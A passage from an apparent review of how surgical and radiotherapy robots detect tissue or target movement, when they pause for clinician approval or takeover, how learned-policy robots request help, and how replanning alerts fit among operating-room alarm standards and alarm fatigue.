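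The best available figure for how often the monitor stops an operation is about one in 19, based on *Results of total hip replacement using the Robodoc surgical assistant system* (Schulz, Seide and colleagues, 2007). They replaced 143 hips between 1997 and 2002, followed up 97 of them completely, and counted robot-related technical complications in nine. According to Dungy and Netravali, five of the nine were pauses by the motion monitor, and each led to re-registration and a slightly longer operation.

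Schulz and colleagues counted these pauses as complications and considered the total high. Dungy and Netravali, a paid consultant to the manufacturer and one of its employees, describe the same pauses as the monitor working as designed. Both views are reasonable, since a pause can prevent a bad cut and still delay the operation. We can't tell which of the five pauses were necessary without knowing how far each bone had moved.

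Newer regulatory documents do not update the figure. The FDA summary for a revised ROBODOC cleared in 2014, reproduced by Innolitics, lists a "Smart Bone Motion Monitor" that the manufacturer had tested on the bench and in simulated use. The summary for the knee version, whose trial enrolled 115 patients, mentions that two recovery markers were left in one patient but does not give how many times bone movement stopped the robot.

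### A monitor in the wrong place

The monitor can also miss a movement. *Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA* (Rhyu, Chun and colleagues, 2012) reports a hip replacement in a 73-year-old woman in which planning and registration went normally. Near the end of milling, the team noticed a change in the sound, stopped the robot and found it had cut a hole of about 1.5 by 8 cm through the outer side of the thigh bone. They rebuilt the bone with a long stem, a bone graft and wires. Afterwards, they found that the motion monitor was less than 5 mm from the clamp holding the bone.

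A bone clamped at one end pivots about the clamp, so a point near the clamp hardly moves even when the far end moves a long way. Rhyu and colleagues reproduced this with a model thigh bone by mounting the monitor at six distances from the clamp and moving the far end until the robot stopped.

| Distance from clamp to monitor | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
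| Movement before the robot stopped | 45.3 mm | 39.3 mm | 25.3 mm | 18.7 mm | 15.7 mm | 16.7 mm |

If *d* is the movement of the far end, *r* the distance from the clamp to the monitor and *R* the distance from the clamp to the far end, the monitor itself moves by

*m* = *d* × *r* / *R*

Between 2 and 5 cm, *d* × *r* is nearly constant, as it would be if the monitor always fired after moving the same distance. Assuming *R* is 350 mm, that distance is about 2.2 mm. The results at 1 and 6 cm fit this model less well.

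Rhyu and colleagues recommend placing the monitor at least 5 cm from the clamp so that the robot can detect movements of more than 2 mm at the level of the implant's tip. The manufacturer's technical guide did not cover this. The monitor may therefore have had a sensible threshold and worked correctly but still missed a movement that ruined the cut.

Markers on the tissue that a robot is suturing could have the same problem. Stay sutures hold the bowel much as the clamp holds the bone, so a marker near a stay suture would move less than tissue further away. If the edge of the bowel swings about a stay suture and a marker 10 mm from it moves 2 mm, tissue 30 mm from it moves about 6 mm. The marker's movement would be too small to trigger STAR's 3 mm rule. Designers would therefore have to specify how far the markers should be from the stay sutures, as well as how far they may move.

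### Soft tissue and abandoned operations

A bone motion monitor also gives no information about the tissue around the bone. In *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017) explain that the surgeon has to move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot. In *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy*, surgeons abandoned ten robotic knee replacements, four of them because the patellar tendon got in the way of milling. The other six failed at registration because severe deformity had destroyed the landmarks.

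Surgeons still do this job with newer robots. In *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (2026), the surgeon supervised the milling to protect the soft tissue. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* advises surgeons to watch the operating field as well as the screen, because the MAKO system recognises only bone.

Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their knee replacements and cite a rate as high as 22% elsewhere. They attribute such cases to the robot's inflexibility, including errors where it calculates that the knee is outside its working range. The 22% apparently comes from a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* lists 22 abandoned operations in that study, ten of them after milling had begun, but gives a total of 62 operations, which would make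 the rate 35%.

Finishing by hand can also cause harm. Liow and colleagues report that 3.2% of their patients needed early revision surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. In one patient, the shin part of the implant was too far to the side and had to be revised at 20 months. Their percentages would fit a group of 31 patients, in which 3.2% is one person, so the size of the risk is very uncertain. The finding still matters for suturing robots, because a surgeon might have to take over halfway around a join.

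### Following the bone instead of stopping

A robot can also follow the bone when it moves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy*, studied this with the SkyWalker, a robot that holds a cutting guide while the surgeon saws. A camera tracks markers on the thigh and shin bones, and the arm continually moves the guide to keep it aligned with the planned cut.

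One study compared 30 knee replacements that used motion-following with 30 in which a rigid holder kept the leg still. Staff made unplanned adjustments to the leg's position in 24 operations with the holder and in none with motion-following. Cuts made with motion-following were also closer to the planned thickness, with an average error of 0.53 mm compared with 0.82 mm. These operations took an average of 118.8 minutes, compared with 133.9 with the holder. About seven of the 15 minutes saved came before the first incision and the rest during surgery.

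The difference in adjustments may be partly due to incomplete records, because moving the leg is less disruptive when the robot follows it, and staff may not have noted it. Li and colleagues reviewed past operations rather than randomising patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, although unaffiliated surgeons extracted the data. Knee function after six months did not differ significantly.

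The result supports automatic updating when the target moves without changing shape. In bowel, this would apply only when a whole loop shifts.

### Radiation that follows breathing

Radiosurgery treats a tumour with narrow beams of radiation from many directions. The CyberKnife carries its radiation source on a robotic arm, and its Synchrony software moves the beam with the tumour as the patient breathes.

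*An adaptive fuzzy prediction model for real time tumor tracking in radiotherapy* describes a system that estimates a tumour's position from the movement of the chest. An infrared system records three markers on a vest about 25 times a second, and occasional X-rays show metal clips in or near the tumour. From these measurements, the software builds a correlation model that links the markers' positions to the tumour's. The software also has to predict slightly ahead because the robot's arm takes time to respond. A tumour moving at 10 mm per second would travel 1.15 mm during a delay of 115 milliseconds.

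During treatment, the system checks the model's predictions against new X-rays. If the tumour's actual position differs from the prediction by more than a preset limit, the beam stops and the system needs a new model (*Comparing dosimetric performance of robust and planning target volume‐based optimization*, 2025). The planned pattern of radiation around the tumour stays the same. The planners in that study also added a 3 mm margin around the tumour to allow for positioning errors.

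*Comprehensive target geometric errors and margin assessment in stereotactic partial breast irradiation* describes a check every minute during breast treatments, with an update if needed. Frequent updates matter because the relation between chest and tumour drifts. *Evaluation of tracking accuracy of the CyberKnife system* cites an estimate by Malinowski and colleagues that an alarm would occur after 1.1 minutes on average if nobody updated the model of this relation. Updating the model during treatment kept the error from growing.

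*Patient-specific factors associated with tumour motion in lung stereotactic body radiation therapy* lists coughs, deep breaths, pauses in breathing, patient movement and machine errors as reasons for a pause other than the drift, based on CyberKnife logs from 109 patients and 525 treatment sessions. Some deviations disappear when normal breathing returns, but most disrupt the model, which then has to be rebuilt.

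A published rate of pauses for CyberKnife patients is hard to find. More detail is available for the Radixact, a machine from the same manufacturer that uses a version of Synchrony but delivers radiation from a rotating ring. Its model needs at least five X-rays, or eight if it allows for the tumour taking one path as the patient breathes in and another as they breathe out. *Technical note*, a paper on tracking changes in the relation between tumour and chest, adds that the model gives the newest X-rays the most weight.

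In *Markerless tumor tracking for lung SBRT with the Radixact Synchrony system* (2025), the team set one 3 mm limit on the gap between the model's prediction and the latest X-ray, and another on the software's own estimate of its error. The system can therefore respond when the estimated error in the tumour's position is large, even if it has not measured a large movement. The team also set a 10-second delay before an automatic pause, which gives a brief disturbance time to pass.

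*The Early Experience of Synchrony in Ultra-Hypofractionation for Prostate Cancer* (2025) gives some idea of how much time motion checks add. The beam was on for an average of 586.5 seconds instead of the planned 514.9, an increase of 13.9%. The study had only five patients, and the settings suggest they were treated on a Radixact rather than a CyberKnife.

In tests on an artificial lung, Radixact Synchrony's pauses did not consistently match its tracking errors. *Commissioning Tests of Radixact Synchrony Using Patient-Specific 3D-Printed Lung Phantom Inserts* (2025) reports eight cases, each tested with both typical and fast breathing. The system paused because its model had aged in one case with typical breathing and in four with fast breathing. Under fast breathing, it paused in one case whose largest error was 2 mm but continued in three cases with errors of 3 mm. The pause under typical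 breathing came when the error stayed below 1 mm. Some of these pauses may have been sensible precautions, since an old model can fail later, but a pause does not prove that the beam was off target.

### Needle robots and planned scans

A needle can bend or slip on its way to a target, and the tissue around it can move. CT-guided needle robots account for this using scans taken during insertion.

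According to *Review of robotic systems for thoracoabdominal puncture interventional surgery* (2024), XACT Robotics' ACE robot sits on the patient's body, and the physician starts and stops the needle with a foot pedal. If a new CT image shows that the needle has left its path, the robot corrects the needle's course without anyone withdrawing and reinserting it. A breathing sensor helps compensate for the patient's movement.

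*Robotic-Assisted Computed Tomography-Guided Percutaneous Bone Procedures* (2026) reports 89 successful needle insertions into bone, each of which required a planned scan partway through. Physicians corrected the needle's path in 29 of them, about a third. Of these, 28 needed one correction, and one needed six because the needle kept slipping on the hard surface of the bone. The physicians completed 19 of the 29 without another scan. The needle tips ended an average of 2 mm to the side of the planned position.

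These counts exclude failed insertions, so they may make the procedure look easier than it was. They also don't show how many of the corrected needles would otherwise have missed. *Robotic CT-guided out-of-plane needle insertion* compared insertions with and without a correction in pigs. The researchers aimed a robot at targets 1 mm wide in the kidneys and hip muscles. When they adjusted the needle's direction after a scan, it ended an average of 2.5 mm from the centre of the target. Without the adjustment, the average was 5.0 mm. Each group had only six insertions, but the experiment isolates the benefit of a correction, which neither of STAR's trials did.

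A larger trial would not necessarily show whether the scans help. *Comparison of robotic versus manual needle insertion for CT-guided intervention* (2025), a randomised trial, found the robot no less accurate than a physician inserting the needle by hand. But it compared two whole methods, so the result can't be attributed to the scans.

Unlike a trigger, a scan at a planned point doesn't depend on a sensor detecting movement, so a badly placed sensor can't prevent it. However, some scans add time and radiation exposure without changing anything, as happened with 60 out of 89 in the bone study. The physician also has to recognise the error in the image, and movement after the scan can still go unnoticed.

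### When the lung no longer matches the scan

In robotic bronchoscopy, a physician steers a thin robotic catheter through the airways, usually to biopsy a small growth called a nodule. The software plots a route on a CT scan taken before the procedure. Some systems, such as Intuitive's Ion, sense the catheter's shape with an optical fibre along its length, and others track its tip in an electromagnetic field.

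Both methods locate the catheter but not the nodule. *Bronchoscopic Ablation and Intratumoral Therapies for Lung Cancer* (2026) explains that the planning scan shows the lung after a full breath in, but parts of the lung may have collapsed by the time of the procedure. Anaesthesia, the ventilator, the patient's position and the bronchoscope can all contribute to this mismatch, known as CT-to-body divergence. *Robotic bronchoscopy in early lung cancer* (2026) warns that a catheter may therefore stay steady at the planned point while the nodule is somewhere else.

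The map can still be wrong near the nodule after the initial registration. In *Robotic-assisted bronchoscopy combined with digital tomosynthesis for pulmonary nodules characterization* (2026), the team aligned the map with landmarks such as the windpipe and main bronchi. These landmarks are far from a nodule at the edge of the lung, where a small rotation error causes a larger position error and local collapse may have moved the tissue.

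*The Additional Accuracy Gained by Cone Beam CT in Shape-Sensing Robotic Bronchoscopy* (2025) measured how much accuracy improved when physicians added cone-beam CT, a scanner that rotates around the patient during the procedure. With the robot alone, the biopsy tool was in the centre of the nodule in 26.5% of cases and outside it in 29.4%. Divergence affected half of the patients, and nodule size also influenced accuracy. With the scans, the physicians could place the tool more centrally. Most nodules needed only one scan, and each scan took 5 to 8 seconds.

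Physicians who relied on the navigation display would have sampled tissue outside the nodule in 29.4% of cases. This error rate is especially relevant to suturing because these robots had no trigger that could detect that the target had moved.

The robot can now use a new scan to correct its map. *Robotic-assisted bronchoscopy* (2025) describes how a mobile scanner sends images to the Ion, which updates the target's location. The Galaxy, a rival system, has built-in imaging. In its first human trial, physicians reached all 19 nodules and obtained a diagnosis in 17 or 18 of them, depending on how a diagnosis was defined. In *Shape-Sensing Robotic Bronchoscopy with Integrated Mobile Cone-Beam CT Guidance for Intraoperative Localization* (2026), Halawa, Belmonte and colleagues used a robot with an integrated scanner to mark lung tumours for surgeons, with the same dye that STAR uses in its markers.

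Better positioning does not necessarily lead to a better result for the patient, and reported success rates depend heavily on how researchers define success. *Bronchoscopy and the Pulmonologist in Contemporary Lung Cancer Care* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 679 patients, procedures with the Monarch robot produced a diagnosis in 61.6% of patients by a strict definition and 83.2% by the investigators' own. In a randomised trial, a robot obtained tissue from the target in 78% of cases, compared with 76% for an older navigation method. *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions* (2026) cautions that differences in patients, study designs and definitions make results from separate studies hard to compare.

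### Lessons for suturing soft tissue

| | Bone milling | CyberKnife | CT-guided needle | Lung catheter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team or machine measures | Movement of a point on the bone | Tumour position on X-rays, compared with the prediction | Needle position on a scan | Catheter position, and the nodule's position if someone takes a scan |
| Limit | About 2 mm at the monitor, inferred from bench tests | Preset distance, 3 mm in a Radixact series | Physician's judgement | Physician's judgement |
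| Machine's response | Stops cutting | Follows breathing and stops the beam if the model fails | Steers along the corrected path | Updates the target after a scan |
| Clinician's task | Touch the recovery markers | Rebuild the motion model | Scan and correct | Scan and reposition the tool |
| Published frequency | Pauses in 5 of 97 hips | No clear pause rate | Corrections in 29 of 89 insertions | Divergence in half of patients |

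The rates in the last row can't be applied to bowel, and they count different things. A bone robot's pause is counted only if the monitor detects the movement, whereas the needle and lung figures come from scans that teams took deliberately. Those scans and the CyberKnife's regular X-rays support scanning the bowel on a schedule as well as after a trigger, although a suturing robot would need to complete each scan in much less time than STAR takes to make a plan.

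Experience with these machines is less useful for judging whether a surgeon can safely approve a new suture plan. After a bone robot stops, the surgeon realigns the old plan with the bone. After a CyberKnife pause, staff rebuild the motion model and keep the radiation plan. With the needle and the lung catheter, the target remains the same piece of tissue, and the physician looks for a way to reach it. But if bowel stretches or folds, the number and spacing of the stitches may have to change, and the surgeon has to decide whether the new arrangement will hold.

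A suturing robot also has less room for error. Radiation planners can treat a margin around the tumour, and a physician who finds a biopsy needle outside a nodule can often try again. A misplaced stitch may tear the tissue or leave a gap that leaks. The Radixact's 10-second delay would be too long for a suturing robot, because STAR's needle passes through the bowel in half a second.

Stopping is also harder partway through joining bowel. Switching off a beam leaves no instrument in the patient, and a needle can stay where it is while the physician takes a scan. An open bowel under tension may keep changing while the robot waits, so a plan could be out of date by the time the surgeon approves it. The robot would need to measure the tissue again after approval and before the next stitch.

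## Robots that learn from demonstration and have no fixed plan

STAR, the bone-milling robots and the radiation machines all store a plan that software can compare with the patient and display to the clinician. Some newer surgical robots have no such plan. They run a learned policy, which is a neural network that turns camera images directly into robot motions. Researchers train it on demonstrations. The network outputs only the next second or two of movement. The robot carries out part of that movement, takes new images and computes the next motion.

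STAR's 3 mm rule does not suit a robot that has no fixed plan. If the bowel slides 4 mm, a learned policy bases its next motion on an image of the bowel in its new position, so the slip may do no harm. The danger is tissue in a state that the demonstrations did not cover, and the distance the tissue has moved does not measure that. The surgeon also has no stitch positions to inspect before the robot starts, and instead has to approve a step that the robot can identify, a preview of a motion, or the handover of control.

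### SRT-H and the gallbladder

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that performs one stage of gallbladder removal: clipping and cutting the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, usually the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The group includes Axel Krieger of the STAR team, but the robot is a research version of the da Vinci and doesn't use STAR's markers or surface scanner.

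Two neural networks share the work. A high-level network issues instructions in words, and a low-level network turns them into arm movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains the timing. Every three seconds, the high-level network takes the five latest endoscope images and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right"
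- a flag that determines which of the two instructions goes to the low-level network.

The low-level network combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, describe the training data, which contain more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. They divided the stage into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips and makes one cut on each tube, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut. The demonstrators also recorded recoveries by deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place and then correcting it. They were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*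 describes them as surgeons.

Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training. It completed all 17 tasks on each without anyone intervening, though eight organs are too few to establish a low failure rate. In a preliminary comparison, it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly. *SutureBot* (2025), which concerns autonomous suturing, describes the gallbladder tasks as requiring notably less dexterity than suturing. The organs were also on a bench, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing motion or bleeding.

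The robot corrected its own mistakes an average of six times per procedure, or about once every three tasks, according to ZME Science. This press figure does not distinguish trivial corrections from important ones. The project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier overshooting its target, the grasper missing the gallbladder, and the clip applier closing in on both tubes instead of one. In each case the high-level network issued a correction without needing a surgeon's approval.

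The correction flag is probably too unreliable to be used as a trigger for calling the surgeon. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives its accuracy as 95%, which at 20 decisions a minute would mean about one error a minute. SRT-H can tolerate this because it makes a new decision three seconds later. If every flag stopped the robot and displayed a replanning prompt, the surgeon would see frequent false prompts. The network was also much less accurate at choosing a correction than at recognising that something was wrong. It picked the right corrective instruction, out of 18 possible kinds, 70% of the time.

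The robot paused for people to load each new clip and to swap the clip applier for scissors. For the training data, people had also dissected the tissue beforehand so that both tubes were clearly visible. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct, so the policy has no examples of the cases in which a surgeon's check would matter most.

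A person can also correct the robot with a verbal instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". Fierce Biotech reports that the robot responded to voice commands. Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise and could stop the robot and finish by hand, but that the eight operations needed no intervention. Those operations therefore did not test whether a surgeon would notice an error and phrase a correction before the instrument reached the tissue.

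### Appendix removal in live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy in living rabbits. They attached motion sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded surgery on four rabbits, and trained the policy on 849 demonstrations. They then ran it on four other rabbits using two general-purpose robot arms, one holding a grasper and the other a dissector that cuts tissue with an electric current.

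The policy produced 16 small movements at a time, covering 1.6 seconds of a demonstration. The arms carried out three of them before the software computed another set. More frequent updates would not necessarily have been safer. In the researchers' simulator, the share of runs that strained the instrument's entry point beyond the limit rose from 19% with three movements per update to 69% with one.

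In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments and compared the starting state with the range in the demonstrations. The surgeon then handed control to the policy and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases applied: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the dissector, or cutting. The surgeon could take control back at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
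|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time the policy applied current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Robot completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The starting check was advisory, and in two of the three successful operations the surgeon went ahead even though two of the six measurements fell outside the demonstrated range. The range may have been stricter than necessary, or the policy may have succeeded by luck, but three operations are too few to tell which.

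The fourth operation failed at the handover. The left arm's joints were positioned so that it could not move the instrument properly, and a controller that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy had acted. The surgeon finished by hand. A comparison with the demonstrations could not have revealed this problem, because they were recorded with hand-held instruments, which have no robot joints. A handover check therefore has to cover the robot's joint positions as well as the instruments and the tissue.

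The keypresses replaced a network meant to recognise the phase from video. On a rabbit cadaver, this network had moved to the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds because the images differed from its training data. In the live animals, its predictions matched the surgeon's phase at only 24.6% of control steps. In the simulator, the robot brought the closed jaw onto the tissue at the right place, without straining the entry point, in 81% of runs when given the correct phase and 25% when given the network's prediction.

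A keypress resembles approval of a named step, but it was not strictly a checkpoint, because the policy apparently kept moving the arms between keypresses. In the shortest operation, the surgeon had to signal three phase changes in 14.7 seconds, which left little time to inspect anything.

Yee and colleagues used fixed rules for some of the protection. The current came on only if the network's signal passed a threshold twice in a row, the jaw was closed, the system was armed and an operator interlock allowed it. The controller would also abort if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, though the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm under the policy's control. Rules like these work without a plan, but they do not test whether the jaw has closed on the right tissue.

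All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and the whole test took place on one day.

### What the surgeon can approve

The SRT-H robot already stops after each clip and cut, so designers could lock it there until the surgeon approved the next named step. The lock would be most useful before a cut, which is permanent, whereas a misplaced clip may be replaceable. The surgeon could check that all three clips were on the correct tube while an assistant fitted the scissors.

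*SurgeCount* (2026) uses a related arrangement for counting surgical sponges, a task that involves no tissue. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, can choose skills only from a fixed library, and each skill has its own visual check. This limits what the robot can attempt, but a good motion and a bad one can still have the same name. "Clip the left tube" does not specify where on the tube the clip will go. If the network has mistaken one tube for the other, the robot may clip the wrong one even though the surgeon approved the correct instruction.

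A previewed motion would be more specific, but a learned policy's motions are very short. If the rabbit robot made five movements a second, as its control rate suggests, each set of three lasted 0.6 seconds. A surgeon asked to approve every set would have received about 25 requests in the shortest operation, and each preview would have shown too little movement to reveal where the instrument was heading.

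A longer preview has to predict how the tissue will respond. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) does this with a world model, a network that generates video of what a robot's actions would cause. It is designed to evaluate surgical policies, not to obtain approval. The people who labelled its gallbladder videos had to mark a run as failed if an error in the simulated physics affected the outcome, and such errors could also make a preview misleading. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of general robotics, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) warn that a generated video can show success where the real robot would fail. The policy would also recompute its movements from new images after the surgeon approved the preview, so the robot might not follow the motion shown.

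The remaining possibility, used in the rabbit study, is for the surgeon to approve the starting state and then rely on being able to take over control. In general robotics, *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a smooth takeover method for a robotic hand. The software stores the last five seconds of the robot's state, and the operator can return the robot to a point before the error began. A display helps the operator match the robot's pose, and the software then shifts from the robot's last command to the operator's live command over two seconds.

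Surgical robots can use the display and the gradual transfer, but returning to an earlier state would be less useful. Moving the instruments back does not restore tissue they have torn or cut, and reversing while a grasper holds the bowel could cause new damage. Two seconds may also be too long if the surgeon is taking over because of bleeding.

Control can pass gradually between the surgeon and the robot. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* mentions a form of shared control, associated with STAR, that blends the surgeon's commands with the robot's according to confidence. This avoids abrupt transfers but leaves no single moment at which the surgeon approves what happens next.

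### Requests for help based on uncertainty

If the robot has no plan that can go out of date, a trigger can instead estimate whether the policy is likely to succeed. Thompson and colleagues did this for surgical tissue by comparing the outputs of five networks. Most other work comes from general robotics. Wan and colleagues distinguish between methods in which a person decides when to take over and methods in which the robot requests help. ThriftyDAgger, a method of the second kind, requests help when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, and it limits how much human help the robot may use. Another method, HG-DAgger, derives an uncertainty threshold from moments when human drivers took over from a self-driving policy.

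An unfamiliar image does not always indicate danger. Kim and colleagues put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood. The training data contained no tissue that looked like this, but SRT-H still performed well. A trigger based only on how much the image differed from earlier ones might have called the surgeon unnecessarily.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, try to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the robot's inability to do it. They tested their method in simulation and on a physical robot handling objects, not in surgery. It works as follows:

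1. The policy generates several possible motions from the current image.
2. A world model predicts the images that would follow from each motion. The software feeds the last predicted image back to the policy to extend the motion, and repeats this until the outcomes are distinguishable.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words.
4. The software adds the option "none of the above", and the model assigns a probability to every option given the user's instruction.
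5. The software keeps the options whose probability exceeds a calibrated cutoff.
6. If one motion remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to intervene, and the researchers use that intervention to improve the policy.

The calibration in step 5 uses practice runs in which people have marked the correct options. Each run gets the score

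*κ* = 1 − *p*

where *p* is the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any point in the run. A high score means that the model nearly dismissed a correct answer. To keep the correct options in at least 90% of similar runs, the standard procedure, called conformal prediction, takes a score *q* that about 90% of the practice runs do not exceed. The software then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

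Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the cutoff is 30%. A surgeon tells a robot to "clip the tube", and the model assigns a probability of 55% to clipping the left tube, 35% to clipping the right tube and 10% to "none of the above". The two clipping motions pass the cutoff, so the robot asks which tube the surgeon means. If the model assigned 90% to the left tube, the robot would clip it without asking.

Calibration can compensate for an overconfident model. Such a model gives low probabilities to correct options in the practice runs, which raises *q* and lowers the cutoff. More options then pass the cutoff, and the robot asks more often. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without calibration.

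### Confident error

The main weakness of these triggers is that a network can be confident and wrong. In the example, if the network gave the wrong tube a 90% probability, only one motion would be above the cutoff, and the robot would clip that tube without asking for help. The 90% guarantee does not rule this out, because it is an average over runs like those used for calibration. It can hold overall while the method fails repeatedly on a rare kind of patient. If the calibration runs excluded organs in which the artery crossed the duct, as the training data for SRT-H did, the guarantee would not cover such organs.

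Comparing several networks does not remove the problem, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. The phase network in the rabbit study could make a trigger unreliable in another way. It had to output one of four phases however strange the image was, and the software only allowed the phase to advance, so it could not go back to correct an early error.

A policy can match the demonstrations well and still be unsafe. When Yee and colleagues let training adjust more layers of the network that processed the images, the policy's average error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142. In the simulator, however, the share of runs that strained the entry point beyond the limit rose from 6% to 69%. A team that chose a policy by test error alone would have picked one of the least safe versions.

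Wan and colleagues find a general trade-off in their survey. Signals from the policy itself are easy to obtain at any time, but they are only indirect evidence about the task because they describe the network. Human judgement and explicit physical criteria are more direct, but consulting people takes time and effort, and a physical criterion depends on accurate measurements. For a surgical robot, this favours adding uncertainty triggers to fixed limits and scheduled checks by the surgeon, not replacing them. With those limits and checks in place, a robot that confidently mistook the artery for the duct would still have to stop before cutting.

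## Designing the alert and the approval screen

Stopping before a cut protects the patient only if someone notices that the robot is waiting and can judge what it is about to do. The replanning alert has to get that person's attention in a room where other machines already sound an alarm every one to three minutes, and the screen has to show enough information for them to assess the plan properly before approving it.

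### Alarms already in the operating room

Schmid and colleagues (2011) recorded every alarm from the patient monitor and the anaesthesia workstation during 25 planned heart operations. They counted 8,975 alarms, an average of 359 per operation or 1.2 a minute. About 80% had no effect on treatment.

In an earlier analysis, apparently of the same operations, Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues sorted 6,406 alarms after excluding purely technical and unchanging ones (*Patient monitor and ventilation workstation alarming patterns during cardiac surgery*, 2009). Of these, 1,954 were invalid, and another 937 were valid but needed no response. The researchers judged that the other 3,515 did need a response, but the anaesthetists responded to only 1,742 of them. Some of the rest may have repeated a warning about a problem the team was already treating, so they were not necessarily neglected.

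Alarms are less frequent in less risky operations. *Intra-operative monitoring* (de Man, Greuters and Boer, 2013) found one alarm every 2.9 minutes across 38 operations. It classed 64% of alarms as clinically irrelevant and only 5% as needing immediate intervention. The rate rose to about one a minute while patients were going under anaesthesia or waking up.

More recent figures from intensive care are no better. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, a 2023 audit, found that each bed's monitor produced a new alarm about every 88 seconds and that staff acted on 5% of them.

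Most of these alarms are not malfunctions. *Irrelevant Alarms*, from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, separates technically false alarms from correct ones that make no clinical difference. A replanning prompt could likewise be useless because camera noise triggered it or because the software could have corrected a real shift by itself.

If a suturing robot raised one prompt during an hour-long join, the team would hear it among about 21 other alarms at de Man and colleagues' rate, or 72 at Schmid and colleagues'. Another similar beep would be a poor way to get the team's attention.

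Some software alerts much less often. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* reports 1.7 alerts per hour of anaesthesia. Only about one alert in 20 used red scrolling text, a beeping tone or a page to the clinician. Nearly all of these were for very low blood pressure that had lasted more than ten minutes.

### Priority levels in IEC 60601-1-8

IEC 60601-1-8 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for alarms on medical equipment. The current version, Edition 2.2 of *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), combines the 2006 edition with amendments from 2012 and 2020. The 2020 amendment added definitions of terms such as alarm fatigue and nuisance alarm signal.

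The standard distinguishes the alarm condition, which is the problem, from the alarm signal, which is the sound or light. According to the Johner Institute, a regulatory consultancy, the standard also separates physiological conditions, which arise from a monitored variable in the patient, from technical ones. Bowel that has moved 4 mm would probably count as physiological, and a marker hidden by blood as technical. The two need different messages, because when a marker is hidden, the surgeon has to clean the camera before there is a new plan to judge.

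The European version, *EN 60601-1-8:2007/A2:2021* (2021), also requires manufacturers to use risk analysis to assign each alarm condition a high, medium or low priority. Someone must respond immediately to a high-priority condition, respond promptly to a medium-priority one, and be aware of a low-priority one. The priority depends on how serious the harm would be if nobody responded and how quickly it would develop.

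| Possible harm if nobody responds | Too fast for a person to correct | Slow enough to correct if someone acts promptly | Slower still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm signal |

The priority of a replanning prompt depends on what the robot is doing while it waits. If it has withdrawn the needle and slackened the thread, a slow answer mainly lengthens the operation, so the prompt could be a low-priority alarm or an advisory, which the standard keeps separate from alarms. If the robot is pulling on a thread that could tear the bowel within minutes, the prompt should be at least medium priority. Bleeding around a half-placed needle would justify a high-priority alarm, but the message should tell the surgeon to take over, because approving new stitch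 positions would not stop the bleeding.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists use the term "cry wolf" for the loss of response that follows repeated false alarms. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) presents a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, with an imperfect automated aid for one of them. On average, participants complied with 44% of alarms without checking them. Compliance rose by roughly 7 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of alarms that were correct, and checking became less common.

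Participants were more likely to check an alarm than to follow it blindly unless more than about 70% of alarms were correct. That threshold is a rough estimate, because only three of the pooled articles reported how often people checked alarms.

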